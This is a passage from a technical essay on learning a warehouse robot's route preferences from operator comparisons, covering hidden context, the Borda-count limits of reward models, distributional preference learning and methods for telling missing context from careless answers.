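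They measure this gap by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when people often do things that the model considers nearly impossible. For the crossing and the detour in the longer task, with A closed for 15% of the questions, the divergence is 0.78 for the cost-dependent model with $\beta = 1$ and 0.008 for a constant accuracy of 0.8. The bound doesn't apply here, because it concerns demonstrations and because the jump from $\hat{p}$ to $1-\hat{p}$ violates the smoothness condition. Even where it applies, it is reassuring only if the gap is small, and a prohibition makes the gap large for any model that treats easy questions as almost error-free.

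### A simulation that includes context

A modest change to the 2019 simulations would test the claim about missing context. The researchers could keep one of their maps and give the simulated operator several sets of weights. One area would be closed for 15% of the questions, and another would have a lower weight for the 20% asked during the night shift. The operator would answer without mistakes, according to the weights in force at the time. The learner would receive only the routes and answers, as before.

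The researchers would also simulate a careless operator with fixed weights and the same average accuracy, whose errors are equally likely on every pair of routes. If the learner did worse with the first operator, the cause would be that context concentrates errors on certain pairs. In a second run, each context would last for ten questions in a row instead of changing at random. This would show the effect of clustered errors, which the assumption of independent answers rules out. Both runs should include a learner that assumes constant accuracy and one that assumes accuracy depends on cost, with $\beta$ set to give the same average accuracy, because a closure affects the two very differently.

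The simulation would also need a suitable measure of success. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) lists a stationary reward function, one that doesn't change over time, among the conditions for combining demonstrations with comparisons. Path error relies on a similar assumption, because it compares the learned route with the best one at a single set of true weights. In the three-route example, the middle route has a path error of zero on an ordinary day and 27% at night, when the direct route is better. During the closure, its path error is 100% if the closed area has a weight of 10 and more than 1,200% if the weight is 100, though the operator's answers are the same either way. Counting how often the robot drives into the closed area would be more informative for closures.

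## When context-driven errors do not cancel out

The doubting learner relies on right answers outnumbering wrong ones for every pair of routes. Missing context can undermine this in several ways. Most of the answers may come from one context, or a long run of answers may share a single cause. The majorities for different pairs may be inconsistent with each other, and even when they are consistent, the outvoted answers may concern the most serious situations. The calculations below use $\hat{p} = 0.8$ and assume an operator who never misclicks.

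### A context behind most of the answers

So far, 20% of the questions have come during the night shift. Suppose the operator has more time at night and answers 55% of the questions during that shift instead. Closures of area A still account for 15%, which leaves 30% for ordinary days. The operator prefers the middle route to the direct one only on ordinary days and during closures, so the middle route wins 45% of these comparisons.

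If the robot compares the two routes 100 times, the direct route should win about 55 times, ten more than the middle one. Each extra win multiplies the odds in favour of the direct route by 4, so the final odds are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. The learner therefore strongly favours the direct route, even though the middle route is better under the ordinary-day weights.

More questions make this worse. After 10 answers, the direct route leads 50% of the time and the middle route 26%, and they tie the rest of the time. After 100 answers, the direct route leads 82% of the time, and after 1,000 it almost always does. A lower $\hat{p}$ only slows the learner down. With $\hat{p}$ at 0.6, the same ten extra wins give odds of 58 to 1, but after 300 answers the odds are typically about 190,000 to 1.

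Whether the direct route is a mistake depends on when the robot drives. The operator wants the direct route on most trips if 55% of them are also at night, but not if the robot drives mainly by day.

### Ten answers with one cause

With the original shares of 65% ordinary days, 20% nights and 15% closures, the operator prefers the middle route to the long one 85% of the time, which is above one half. But suppose a crew closes area A for an afternoon, and the robot asks the operator to compare the two routes ten times before the crew leaves. The operator picks the long route each time, and the odds in that route's favour again reach a million to one. After the area reopens, the learner needs ten answers for the middle route to return to even odds.

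For a learner that assumes independent answers, the probability of ten false ones in a row is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. But if every session of questions falls within a single context, a whole session of such answers happens 15% of the time. With $z$ for the circumstances of the session, the correct likelihood is

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{answers} \mid w) = \sum_z \mathbb{P}(z) \prod_k \mathbb{P}(\text{answer}_k \mid w, z)$$

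This formula multiplies the probabilities of the answers within each context and then averages over the contexts. The doubting learner uses a single accuracy for every answer, which amounts to averaging before multiplying. The two calculations agree only if a new context is drawn for each question. At the other extreme, if a session's answers are all true with probability 0.8 and all false otherwise, ten identical answers should shift the odds by a factor of 4, the same as one answer.

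More sessions help, but slowly. Suppose the robot asks 30 questions about this pair in three sessions of ten, each in its own context. There is a 6% chance that at least two of the sessions take place during closures, and the learner then favours the long route by at least a million to one. If each question were asked on a separate occasion, the chance that most of the 30 answers favoured the long route would be about one in a million.

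Chen, Hassani and Krause study a general form of this problem in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*. They place a hidden root cause between the test results and what the learner wants to know. In their example, a doctor runs tests to choose a treatment. The results are independent given the patient's condition, but not given only the best treatment, because several conditions can have the same best treatment. In the warehouse, the root cause would be the operator's ordinary weights together with the day's circumstances, and the learner would want to know which route is best on an ordinary day.

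A common strategy is to ask the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the target the most. When a hidden root cause lies between the target and the answers, this strategy can perform arbitrarily badly, because some questions are useful only in combination. Suppose the operator's ordinary weight for A is either 1 or 3, and the robot can ask about the longer task, where crossing A takes 10 minutes and driving around it takes 19. The operator picks the detour only if A is closed, so this answer alone provides no information about the ordinary weight. But it shows whether to believe an answer of "long over middle" from the same afternoon. The strategy would still work in this example if the robot asked about middle and long first, since the question about the longer task would then become informative, but Chen and colleagues show that the strategy fails badly in other cases.

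Their own algorithm, ECED, extends the method of Golovin and colleagues, which cuts links between hypotheses. When answers can be false, a link can't safely be cut, so ECED weakens it instead, and only when the answer is not the most likely one under a root cause it connects. ECED also subtracts a correction that reduces the score of an uninformative test to zero. A simpler rule, which multiplies a link's strength by the probability of the answer under the two root causes it connects, can favor useless tests. In a three-cause example, it gives a coin toss a score of 0.18 and a perfectly reliable, informative test only 0.112. For yes-or-no tests, the researchers prove that ECED needs nearly as few tests as an optimal strategy with a somewhat lower probability of error.

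The designer still has to list the possible root causes and their probabilities. ECED also assumes that the remaining noise affects each test independently. If the designer doesn't list closures as a possible cause, they count as noise and violate that assumption. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) requires less information about an unrecorded context, even one that never changes, but it relies on proxy variables, which are recorded quantities that carry information about that context.

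### Majorities in a cycle

Even if each answer comes from a new occasion, the majority answers may not match any set of weights. Suppose the operator's questions are split equally among three contexts.

| Weights for A and B | Direct | Middle | Long | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2.5 | 7.5 | 7 | 8 | Middle, direct, long |
| 3 and 0.5 | 7.5 | 9 | 8 | Direct, long, middle |
| 10 and 2.5 | 16.5 | 16 | 8 | Long, middle, direct |

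The operator prefers middle to direct in two of the three contexts, direct to long in two, and long to middle in two, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Any single pair of weights ranks the three routes by cost, and no ranking can agree with all three majorities. Whichever weights count as the true ones, the operator's accuracy is therefore only one third on at least one comparison. The learner's convergence proof requires an accuracy above one half on every comparison, so it does not apply here for any choice of weights.

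On average the answers favour no route, but chance differences accumulate and the learner treats every extra win as evidence, so its beliefs do not stay near one third each. If the robot asks about each pair 100 times, then over half of the time the odds between any two given routes will be more than 10,000 to 1 in one direction or the other. The learner will usually be nearly certain of one route, and another 300 questions could make it nearly certain of a different one.

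The choice of questions can also decide the result. The middle route wins two thirds of its comparisons with the direct route, so ten extra comparisons between them typically multiply the middle route's odds relative to the direct route by about 100. Ten extra comparisons between the direct and long routes would multiply the direct route's odds relative to the long route by the same factor.

### A rare context with a high cost

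With the original 65/20/15 split, the majority preferences are consistent with one another. The middle route beats the direct one 80% of the time and the long one 85% of the time. After ten questions about each pair, the doubting learner's belief in the middle route is typically above 99.9%. The learner has succeeded by its own standard, since the middle route is best for the ordinary-day weights.

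But if the robot took the middle route on every trip, whatever the circumstances, its average cost would be higher than that of the long route:

$$0.65 \times 7 + 0.20 \times 7 + 0.15 \times 16 = 8.35$$

The long route has a cost of 8 in every context. The middle route takes one minute less than the long route on 85% of trips and 8 minutes more on the other 15%. The direct route has the highest average cost, 8.45. An operator who wanted the lowest average cost would choose the long route, to which the learner assigns almost zero probability.

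The learner can't detect this because an answer records which route is better but not by how much. During a closure, any weight above 2 for area A leads to the same three answers. Those answers therefore don't determine which route has the lower average cost, which is the middle route if the weight is below about 7.7 and the long route if it is higher.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this problem affects every method that learns only from comparisons. Their proof needs only two options and two equally likely contexts. One option always has a utility of 0. The other has a utility of 3 or −1, which averages to 1. Lowering those two values to 1 and −3 changes the average to −1. Each option still wins half of the comparisons, so the data are identical, but the option with the higher average has changed. Any ranking learned from these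 data will be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

The proof allows utility to take any form, but a warehouse learner may be able to do better because travel time is part of the cost and routes that break no rules cost the same in every context. If the robot could compare the middle route with rule-free routes of many different lengths, the middle route would never win against routes shorter than 7 minutes, would win 85% of the time against those between 7 and 16 minutes, and would always win against longer ones. The learner could calculate the average of 8.35 from these shares. If the closure were an absolute prohibition, the share would stay at 85% however long the alternative, and no finite average would exist. But in practice the robot can only show the routes that the building offers.

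### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also work out what happens when a learner fits a single score to each option despite hidden context. They consider the standard logistic model and assume unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs. The fitted scores then rank the options by their Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it as a voting rule in the 18th century. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against the options on the list:

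$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a, b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$, averaged over all contexts. A comparison of an option with itself counts as one half. For the middle route in the original split, the calculation is (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.85)/3, or about 0.72.

| Contexts | Borda count of direct, middle, long | Average cost of direct, middle, long |
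|---|---|---|
| 65% ordinary, 20% night, 15% closed | 0.52, **0.72**, 0.27 | 8.45, 8.35, **8** |
| 30% ordinary, 55% night, 15% closed | **0.63**, 0.60, 0.27 | **7.75**, 8.35, 8 |
| The three contexts of the cycle | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 10.5, 10.67, **8** |

Bold marks the best route by each measure. In the original split, the Borda count ranks the route with the lowest average cost last. In the cycle, it rates all three routes equally, though the operator is never indifferent between any two of them.

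The proof rests on a property of the best-fitting scores. Write $\hat{u}(a)$ for the score of option $a$. At the best fit, no small change to any score can improve the match with the data, which requires for every option that

$$\sum_b \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat{u}(a)-\hat{u}(b))}} = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts if $a$ meets every option once. The right side is the number it achieves on average, which is $n$ times its Borda count. The left side is the same function for every option, evaluated at that option's score, and it rises as the score rises. An option with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score. (The paper proves this by contradiction and includes a penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the ranking.)

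*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this result as the limit for infinitely many comparisons and a fully expressive reward class, meaning a model that can assign any score to any option. A cost function with two weights can do this for three routes if the weights may take any value, but one with a few dozen rules can't do it for the thousands of routes on a real map. An active learner also doesn't spread its questions evenly over all pairs, so the Borda count at best approximates what it learns.

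In the three-route example, however, the doubting learner follows the same rule. An answer about any pair gives the third route a likelihood of 0.5, halfway between the winner's 0.8 and the loser's 0.2. If the robot asks about each pair equally often, its beliefs rank the routes by wins minus losses, which gives the same order as their Borda counts. This doesn't hold on every map, since a comparison may leave another region entirely on one side of the line.

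Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and the average rank options identically if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option, apart from some unusual distributions. Random fluctuations in the operator's impression of each route could meet this condition, but a closure can't, because it affects only the routes through area A and affects them all at once.

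Another of their results explains where the two measures differ. The Borda count can also be computed by ranking all the options in each context and averaging each option's rank across contexts. During a closure, the long route ranks first, the middle route second and the direct route third, whether the weight for A is 10 or 100. Once a route ranks last in a context, any further loss there doesn't change its Borda count.

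The Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option head to head by majority, can have the highest average utility and still lose on the Borda count. In the paper's example, option $a$ beats $b$ and $c$ 60% of the time each, while $b$ beats $c$ 90% of the time. The average utilities are 6 for $a$, 2.8 for $b$ and 2 for $c$, but the Borda count is 0.57 for $a$ and 0.60 for $b$, because $b$ beats $c$ more often than $a$ does. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda-like rules that reward models for language models also have.

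A learner could use a voting rule other than the Borda count. Once it has estimated the share of wins for each pair, it can apply Copeland's rule, for example, which scores each option by the number of majorities it wins minus the number it loses. This could select a Condorcet winner that the Borda count rejects. But in the original split the middle route wins under both rules, because both depend only on the shares, which don't include the severity of a closure.

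If the contexts are different people, the Borda count also rewards strategic answers. Suppose three operators share an account. One answers 50% of the questions using the weights for an ordinary day, another answers 35% using those for the night shift, and the third answers 15% using those for a closure. The middle route wins with a Borda count of 0.67, against 0.57 for the direct route. The operator who wants the direct route could pretend to prefer the long route to the middle one, which would lower the middle route's count to 0.55 and make the direct route win. The false answers would fit weights of 3 and 0.5, so they would not look inconsistent.

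In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) study which preferences remain when a learner pools answers in this way. They divide each user's reward into a personal part and a penalty for unsafe actions that all users share. If the penalty is large enough to outweigh any personal differences over a whole trajectory, every user prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, and the pooled reward keeps that order. A permanent ban on driving through a pedestrian zone would therefore remain in the pooled reward, but a closure that applies to 15% of the questions would not, because the operator is content to cross A in the other contexts.

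They also give a share of the data above which the ranking exactly matches one context's preferences, however strongly the other answers disagree. For three routes, that share is two thirds. With more options it can approach 100%, so the theorem is little help in predicting this problem on a large map. In their experiments with simulated moving robots, one group of users contributed ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward still preferred safe trajectories to unsafe ones, but it gave too high a score to behaviour that only that group wanted.

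### Learning a distribution instead of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy called distributional preference learning (DPL). The model estimates a distribution of scores for each option, rather than a single score, to represent how the option's value changes with the hidden context. One version estimates a mean and a variance for a normal distribution. Another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. Training adjusts these distributions until they predict how often each option wins.

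The researchers use the spread to measure how much the context matters. They define $r^2$ as the variance of the options' mean scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within options, so it is 1 if the context makes no difference. For the true costs of the three routes in the original split, $r^2$ would be about 0.005, because the routes have similar averages while closures change two of their costs by 9 minutes. A low $r^2$ doesn't identify the cause, because the researchers also count careless errors as hidden context.

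In 2023 they tested DPL on a chatbot's reward model, using conversations from the AI company Anthropic that each had two possible replies. Some labels indicated which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but the reward model's input didn't include the criterion. In the original data, the criterion could often be inferred from the conversation, because harmful requests mostly appeared with harmlessness labels. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then trained versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and tested them on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot respond harmfully.

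| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

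The risk-averse versions judge a reply by the lowest 1% of its estimated distribution. A harmful but helpful reply gets a high average score and a wide spread, so this rule penalises it. Without risk aversion, both DPL models preferred the harmful reply more often than the standard model did, so the improvement came from using the spread to penalise such replies.

A lower $r^2$ also indicated the mixture of labels. For the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 with only helpfulness labels, 0.77 with only harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. For the version with ten scores, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. These differences are clear, but the researchers had deliberately hidden the criterion to strengthen the effect. The reduction from 25.1% to 13.4% was also only 22 of the 187 pairs. The percentages come from a small model and jailbreaks from 2023, so they aren't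 a guide to current chatbots.

DPL is also poorly suited to the warehouse because it draws the two options' scores independently when predicting a comparison, even though both routes always face the same context. With the true cost distributions, it would sometimes compare the middle route on an ordinary day with the direct route during a closure. It would therefore predict that the middle route wins 70% of the time, when the true share is 80%. To fit the answers, it would have to learn the wrong distributions.

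Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone cannot uniquely determine the means and variances of such distributions. Adding a constant to every mean, or doubling every mean and standard deviation, leaves all predictions unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two yes-or-no labels for each response, called anchors, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. The shares of positive labels at the two thresholds determine the mean and standard deviation. They report better reward models than with existing methods, both in simulations and on four datasets where people disagreed, though the anchor labels for the datasets came from other reward models or language models.

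In the warehouse, comparisons with rule-free routes of known length could serve as anchors. But the calculation also assumes a normal distribution, and the middle route's cost is always either 7 or 16. The middle route therefore wins 85% of the time against both an 8-minute and a 15-minute rule-free route. No normal distribution gives the same share at two thresholds, and the formula for the standard deviation would divide by zero.

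*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) analyses two datasets in which several people judged the same responses, and finds that their judgements often form clusters or opposite camps instead of varying slightly around an average. The paper's model can learn distributions with several peaks, and does so more often where people disagree more. But we can't tell from a second peak whether it represents another group of people, another situation or another reading of the instructions. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats this as a separate question and studies when pairwise data can identify what a disagreement means.

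### When an average is the right target

A robot that never learns the context has to use one route for all contexts, so it must combine them somehow. The average cost is a sensible target if the operator will accept a loss on one trip for savings on others, and if the questions come from the same mix of contexts as the trips. The night shift can meet these conditions. If operators could state costs in minutes, fitting those numbers by least squares would recover the average directly.

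The average would be misleading for a one-off closure, where the crew has finished and won't return. The learner should then ignore the answers from that afternoon, however many there were, and learn the operator's ordinary weights. The doubting learner is right to treat the contrary answers as errors in this case, if it has enough other answers.

Recurring closures are harder to handle, because an average can't represent a prohibition. The average cost of the middle route is 8.35 if a closure has a weight of 10 and 21.85 if it has a weight of 100. Without information about closures, the robot must always take the long route to be sure of staying out of A during a closure. With the right route for each context, its average cost would be 6.85 instead of 8, so not knowing the context adds at least 1.15 minutes per trip.

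When the contexts are different people, the choice between an average and a ranking is partly a moral one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The Borda count favours leaving the grant out, even though mentioning it would inconvenience the majority only slightly and matters a great deal to the minority. An average would include it. But an average gives more influence to people with the most extreme preferences, and the researchers warn that this could be dangerous. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooled comparisons don't reveal a neutral "human preference". The result depends on who answers, which questions they receive and how the learner combines their answers. A designer who fits a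 single score has made those choices, even if nobody discussed them.

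## Telling missing context from carelessness

When an operator's answers contradict the cost function, asking more questions helps if the operator was careless, but the cost function needs improving if it leaves out context the operator considered. The answers a learner happens to collect often don't show which of these happened, as with the 4 study participants whose answers no weights could reconcile. A designer can find out more by repeating some questions, recording the circumstances and asking the operator for reasons.

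### Repeating a comparison

Suppose two operators each agree with the cost function on 80% of comparisons between the middle and direct routes. One is careless, while the other makes no mistakes but prefers the direct route during the night shift. If the robot asks the careless operator the same question twice, the answers match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), whether the questions are ten minutes or a week apart. The other operator's answers always match within a session if the session stays within one shift. Across sessions they match only 68% of the time, because 20% of sessions fall in the night shift.

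If an operator's answers to repeated comparisons match more often within sessions than across them, that suggests missing context rather than carelessness. Suppose the robot shows ten different comparisons twice each in one session. If a careless operator is 80% accurate on all of them, the chance that all ten pairs of answers match is 0.68¹⁰, or about 2%. Matching answers to a single comparison repeated ten times would be weaker evidence, since the careless operator would give the same answer all eleven times in 8.6% of sessions.

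The two rates can also separate a mixture of causes. In an earlier example, misclicks on 5% of questions lowered the second operator's accuracy from 80% to 77%, and the learner couldn't tell how much of the remaining 23% was carelessness. If $e$ is the misclick rate, answers within a session match with probability $1 - 2e(1-e)$, which is 90.5% here. A designer who measured this rate could work back to $e = 0.05$. The same formula applied to the rate across sessions, 64.6%, gives the overall accuracy $p = 0.77$. The share $s$ of questions for which the operator really prefers the middle route is then

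$$s = \frac{p - e}{1 - 2e} = \frac{0.77 - 0.05}{0.9} = 0.8$$

Psychologists who study choices between gambles use the same approach in true-and-error models. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models of risky decision*, treat reversals within a block of questions as random error, but allow a person's true preferences to change between blocks. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* states the assumptions behind this, which are that errors are independent and that preferences don't change over short periods.

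Memory can violate the first assumption. An operator who recognises a question may repeat the earlier answer, including a careless one.

| Operator | Matching answers within a session | Across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Careless, 80% accurate | 68% | 68% |
| Careless, repeats a remembered answer half the time | 84% | 68% |
| Night shift and 5% misclicks | 90.5% | 65% |
| Night shift, no mistakes | 100% | 68% |
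| Careless, repeats every remembered answer | 100% | 68% |

The last two rows are identical. Experimenters make repeated questions harder to recognise by putting other questions in between and sometimes reversing the order of the options. A warehouse robot could also show routes between a different start and goal, with the same difference in travel time and crossing the same areas.

The second assumption can fail too. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* describes an experiment in which people chose between snacks and saw some pairs twice. They were more likely to choose the same snack again when the pair reappeared sooner. The researchers concluded that preferences change even within one session, though better memory for recent answers would produce a similar pattern. In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan (2023) model preferences that drift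 gradually, which is a third explanation for inconsistent choices, besides carelessness and a change of circumstances.

The test also takes a lot of the operator's time. According to *Individual true and error model* (2020), an accurate analysis of one person requires large samples, and experiments often involve several sessions of an hour or more. Ten repeats may expose an operator who is careless on one question in five, but estimating a misclick rate of 5% takes many more.

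If a dataset contains no exact repeats, a person's answers to similar questions can be compared instead. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores that the same person gave to similar questions in two datasets about language models, and counts a pair as inconsistent if the scores differ by at least 15 points. It finds systematic inconsistencies in both datasets. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than inconsistent answers to the same question, because people may have had a reason to score similar questions differently.

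### Recording the circumstances

With every answer, the robot can store the time, its location and the status of the site, such as which areas have a crew in them. The designer can then check whether the contradictions have something in common.

Suppose the robot compares the middle and direct routes once in each of 20 sessions, 4 of them at night, and the operator picks the direct route 4 times. If contradictions were unrelated to the shift, the chance that all 4 fell on the night sessions would be 1 in 4,845. This calculation works if the designer suspected the night shift beforehand. If the designer instead searches through 20 unrelated circumstances, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem related to the contradictions at the usual 5% threshold. The designer should therefore check any pattern found this way against new answers.

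Even a real link between the answers and the night shift might reflect tiredness. But a tired operator who clicks at random would pick each route half the time, whereas the operator in the example picks the direct route every night. An operator who was guessing would give five such answers in a row 3% of the time. If most answers in some circumstance go against the cost function, that is better evidence of missing context than a smaller rise in errors. A rise to 40% errors at night would fit either explanation, and the designer could repeat questions within a night session to see whether the answers match.

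Missing context may also cause contradictions that all involve the same place. If area A is closed, the resulting contradictions all come from pairs of routes that differ in how often they cross A, however large or small the difference in cost. Careless errors should be spread over all areas and, under the cost-dependent error model, should occur mostly between routes with similar costs.

Automatic filters may miss such patterns. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests several learning algorithms on simulated control tasks in which errors depend on the features of the options, as errors caused by a closure do. Existing methods for removing wrong answers had difficulty detecting these errors.

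If the log doesn't contain the relevant circumstance, the designer can still test whether answers change together. Suppose each session contains the same ten comparisons. A careless operator with 80% accuracy changes an average of 3.2 answers between two sessions, and changes between 1 and 6 answers in 96% of cases. If the operator makes no mistakes but a circumstance that reverses all ten answers is present in 20% of sessions, the average is also 3.2, but the number of changed answers is always 0 or 10.

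*True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) defends two tests based on this idea. One measures how much the number of changed answers varies between pairs of sessions, and the other checks whether that number grows with the time between them. Both tests shuffle the answers many times and recalculate the result to see what chance alone would produce. In experiments with 20 choice problems, some people reversed every answer from one block to another. Even if they had tossed a coin for each answer, this would happen in only about one in a million pairs of blocks. Critics dispute how often the tests give false positives, so a positive result is better treated as a reason to look for a cause than as proof of one.

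### Asking for the reason

Once the robot has found a contradiction, it can show the operator both answers and ask what changed. The operator may say that the second answer was a misclick, or that B is empty at night, which the robot would need many comparisons to work out. Asking only after a contradiction would take less of the operator's time than asking at fixed intervals, as in the user study at the simulated facility, and the questions would be about the answers the robot can't explain.

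An explanation isn't conclusive either. An operator may not remember why they chose a route last week, and when asked what changed, they may come up with a reason for what was only a slip. But a reason usually implies a prediction, which the designer can check with a few more comparisons. If the operator prefers the direct route because B is empty at night, the preference should return on the next night shift and disappear on a night when people are working in B.

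### Estimating confidence in the model

A robot can also estimate from a person's input whether its features are adequate. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for a robot arm that learns when a person pushes it during a task. The method finds the weights that best explain the push, as a conventional learner does, but also checks whether any weights explain it well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to demonstrations.

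For example, a person might push a robot's arm sideways to keep a cup away from their body. If the robot's only feature is the height of the cup above the table, and the push also lowers the arm slightly, a conventional learner infers that the person wants the cup lower. But a small downward push would have lowered the cup just as much with less effort, which suggests that the person wanted something else.

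The robot therefore calculates $u^*$, the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount as the actual push $u$. Let $d = \lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2$ be the difference in squared effort. The cost-dependent error model makes the logarithm of the push's probability equal to $\frac{k}{2}\log\beta - \beta\lambda d$, plus a constant. Here $k$ is the number of components in the push, and $\lambda$ is the weight the model puts on effort. The value of $\beta$ that makes this as large as possible is

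$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

The 2018 version has no $\lambda$. With $k = 7$, $\lambda = 1$ and a squared effort of 10, $\hat{\beta}$ is 7 if the most efficient push has a squared effort of 9.5, but only 0.39 if that push has a squared effort of 1. Bobu and colleagues call $\beta$ the robot's situational confidence, since a low value means no weights explain the input well.

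The robot then adjusts its weights $\hat{\theta}$ according to this confidence:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{new}} = \hat{\theta} - \alpha\, q\,\big(\Phi_{\text{push}} - \Phi_{\text{plan}}\big)$$

$\Phi_{\text{plan}}$ and $\Phi_{\text{push}}$ are the features of the planned movement before and after the push, and $\alpha$ is the size of the learning step. The factor $q$ is the probability that the modelled features explain the push. When $q = 1$, the robot learns as usual, and when $q = 0$, it leaves the weights unchanged. To calculate $q$ from $\hat{\beta}$, the researchers first collected pushes for which they knew whether the intended feature was in the model.

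Twelve people provided these pushes. Each tried to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle, while the robot followed a fixed path without learning. The researchers then ran the method with different sets of features. Confidence was significantly higher when the set included the feature the person wanted to correct (p = 0.0017). When it didn't, confidence was close to zero. The pushes still changed the other features noticeably, so a conventional learner would have learned something false.

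In the user study, another 12 people corrected a robot that used either the new method or a conventional update. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method brought it significantly closer to the desired movement than the conventional update did (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but no significant improvement in how well the robot understood or completed the task. This makes sense, because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it the right one. The researchers told participants which movement to aim for, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with people's own preferences, which may change.

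For demonstrations, the robot keeps a joint belief over the weights and $\beta$. In the experiment, the belief covered 19 weight vectors and nine values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100. The weight vectors all have the same length, because doubling the weights and halving $\beta$ would leave the predictions unchanged. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup past a laptop, and the robot's model included efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

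When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the right weights after 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their body, a preference the model left out, the robot had low confidence in every set of weights. But from another starting position, some demonstrations that avoided the body also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred that the person cared about the laptop. The earlier break area example has the same problem.

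The method can also lose confidence when the cost function leaves nothing out. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, although the best movement under the model lowers it at once. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, and the robot needed all 12 to identify the right weights. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a wrong set of features from a wrong model of how people act.

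They think perhaps the biggest limitation is that a robot may lack the right feature but still explain the input fairly well, and so mistake a fault in its model for slight noise. This is more likely when the model is flexible, and only more varied data can help.

Warehouse comparisons make this problem worse. A single push can look inefficient under every set of weights because it has a direction and a strength, but a single choice between two of the three routes always fits some weights, so low confidence can come only from several answers that conflict. Suppose a learner asked about each pair equally often and estimated the operator's accuracy along with the weights. It would settle on the ordinary-day weights and an accuracy of about 83%, the average of 80%, 85% and 85%, so an operator who makes no mistakes would look slightly careless.

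Learning less from poorly explained input is appropriate for a one-off closure, but it's wasteful for the night shift, because the robot would discount the answers it needs to learn what to do at night.

### Finding features that demonstrations taught poorly

The more recent *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tries to identify which feature needs attention. It starts from the observation that people can't attend to everything while they demonstrate a task. If someone consistently keeps a cup upright but doesn't think about the laptop, the cup's angle varies little between demonstrations, while the distance to the laptop varies a lot.

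A language model first removes features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then measures how much each remaining feature varies across the person's demonstrations and compares this variance with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator either pursued or ignored that feature. It selects the set of neglected features that best explains the variances. High variance doesn't show whether the person is indifferent to a feature or neglected it, so the robot tells the person what it is unsure about, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. When it combines the two sets, it uses the new demonstrations for the features it named and the original ones for the rest.

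The simulations used four relevant features, ten initial demonstrations and up to five additional ones. When the demonstrator had neglected one feature, this method recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features. With two neglected features, the size of the advantage depended on which two.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, after showing its current behaviour, or after explaining which feature it had neglected. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards, the learned behaviour improved by 0.021 after an explanation and became worse by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions. Most of this advantage came from a special weighting that the robot used to combine the demonstrations given after an explanation. Without it, the behaviour in that condition also became worse, by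 0.017, and when the researchers applied the weighting in every condition, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation did change what people did, since most reported concentrating on the named feature. Those who watched the robot's behaviour instead often misidentified the problem. But the researchers ensured that the explanation always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether the robot could detect which feature it had neglected.

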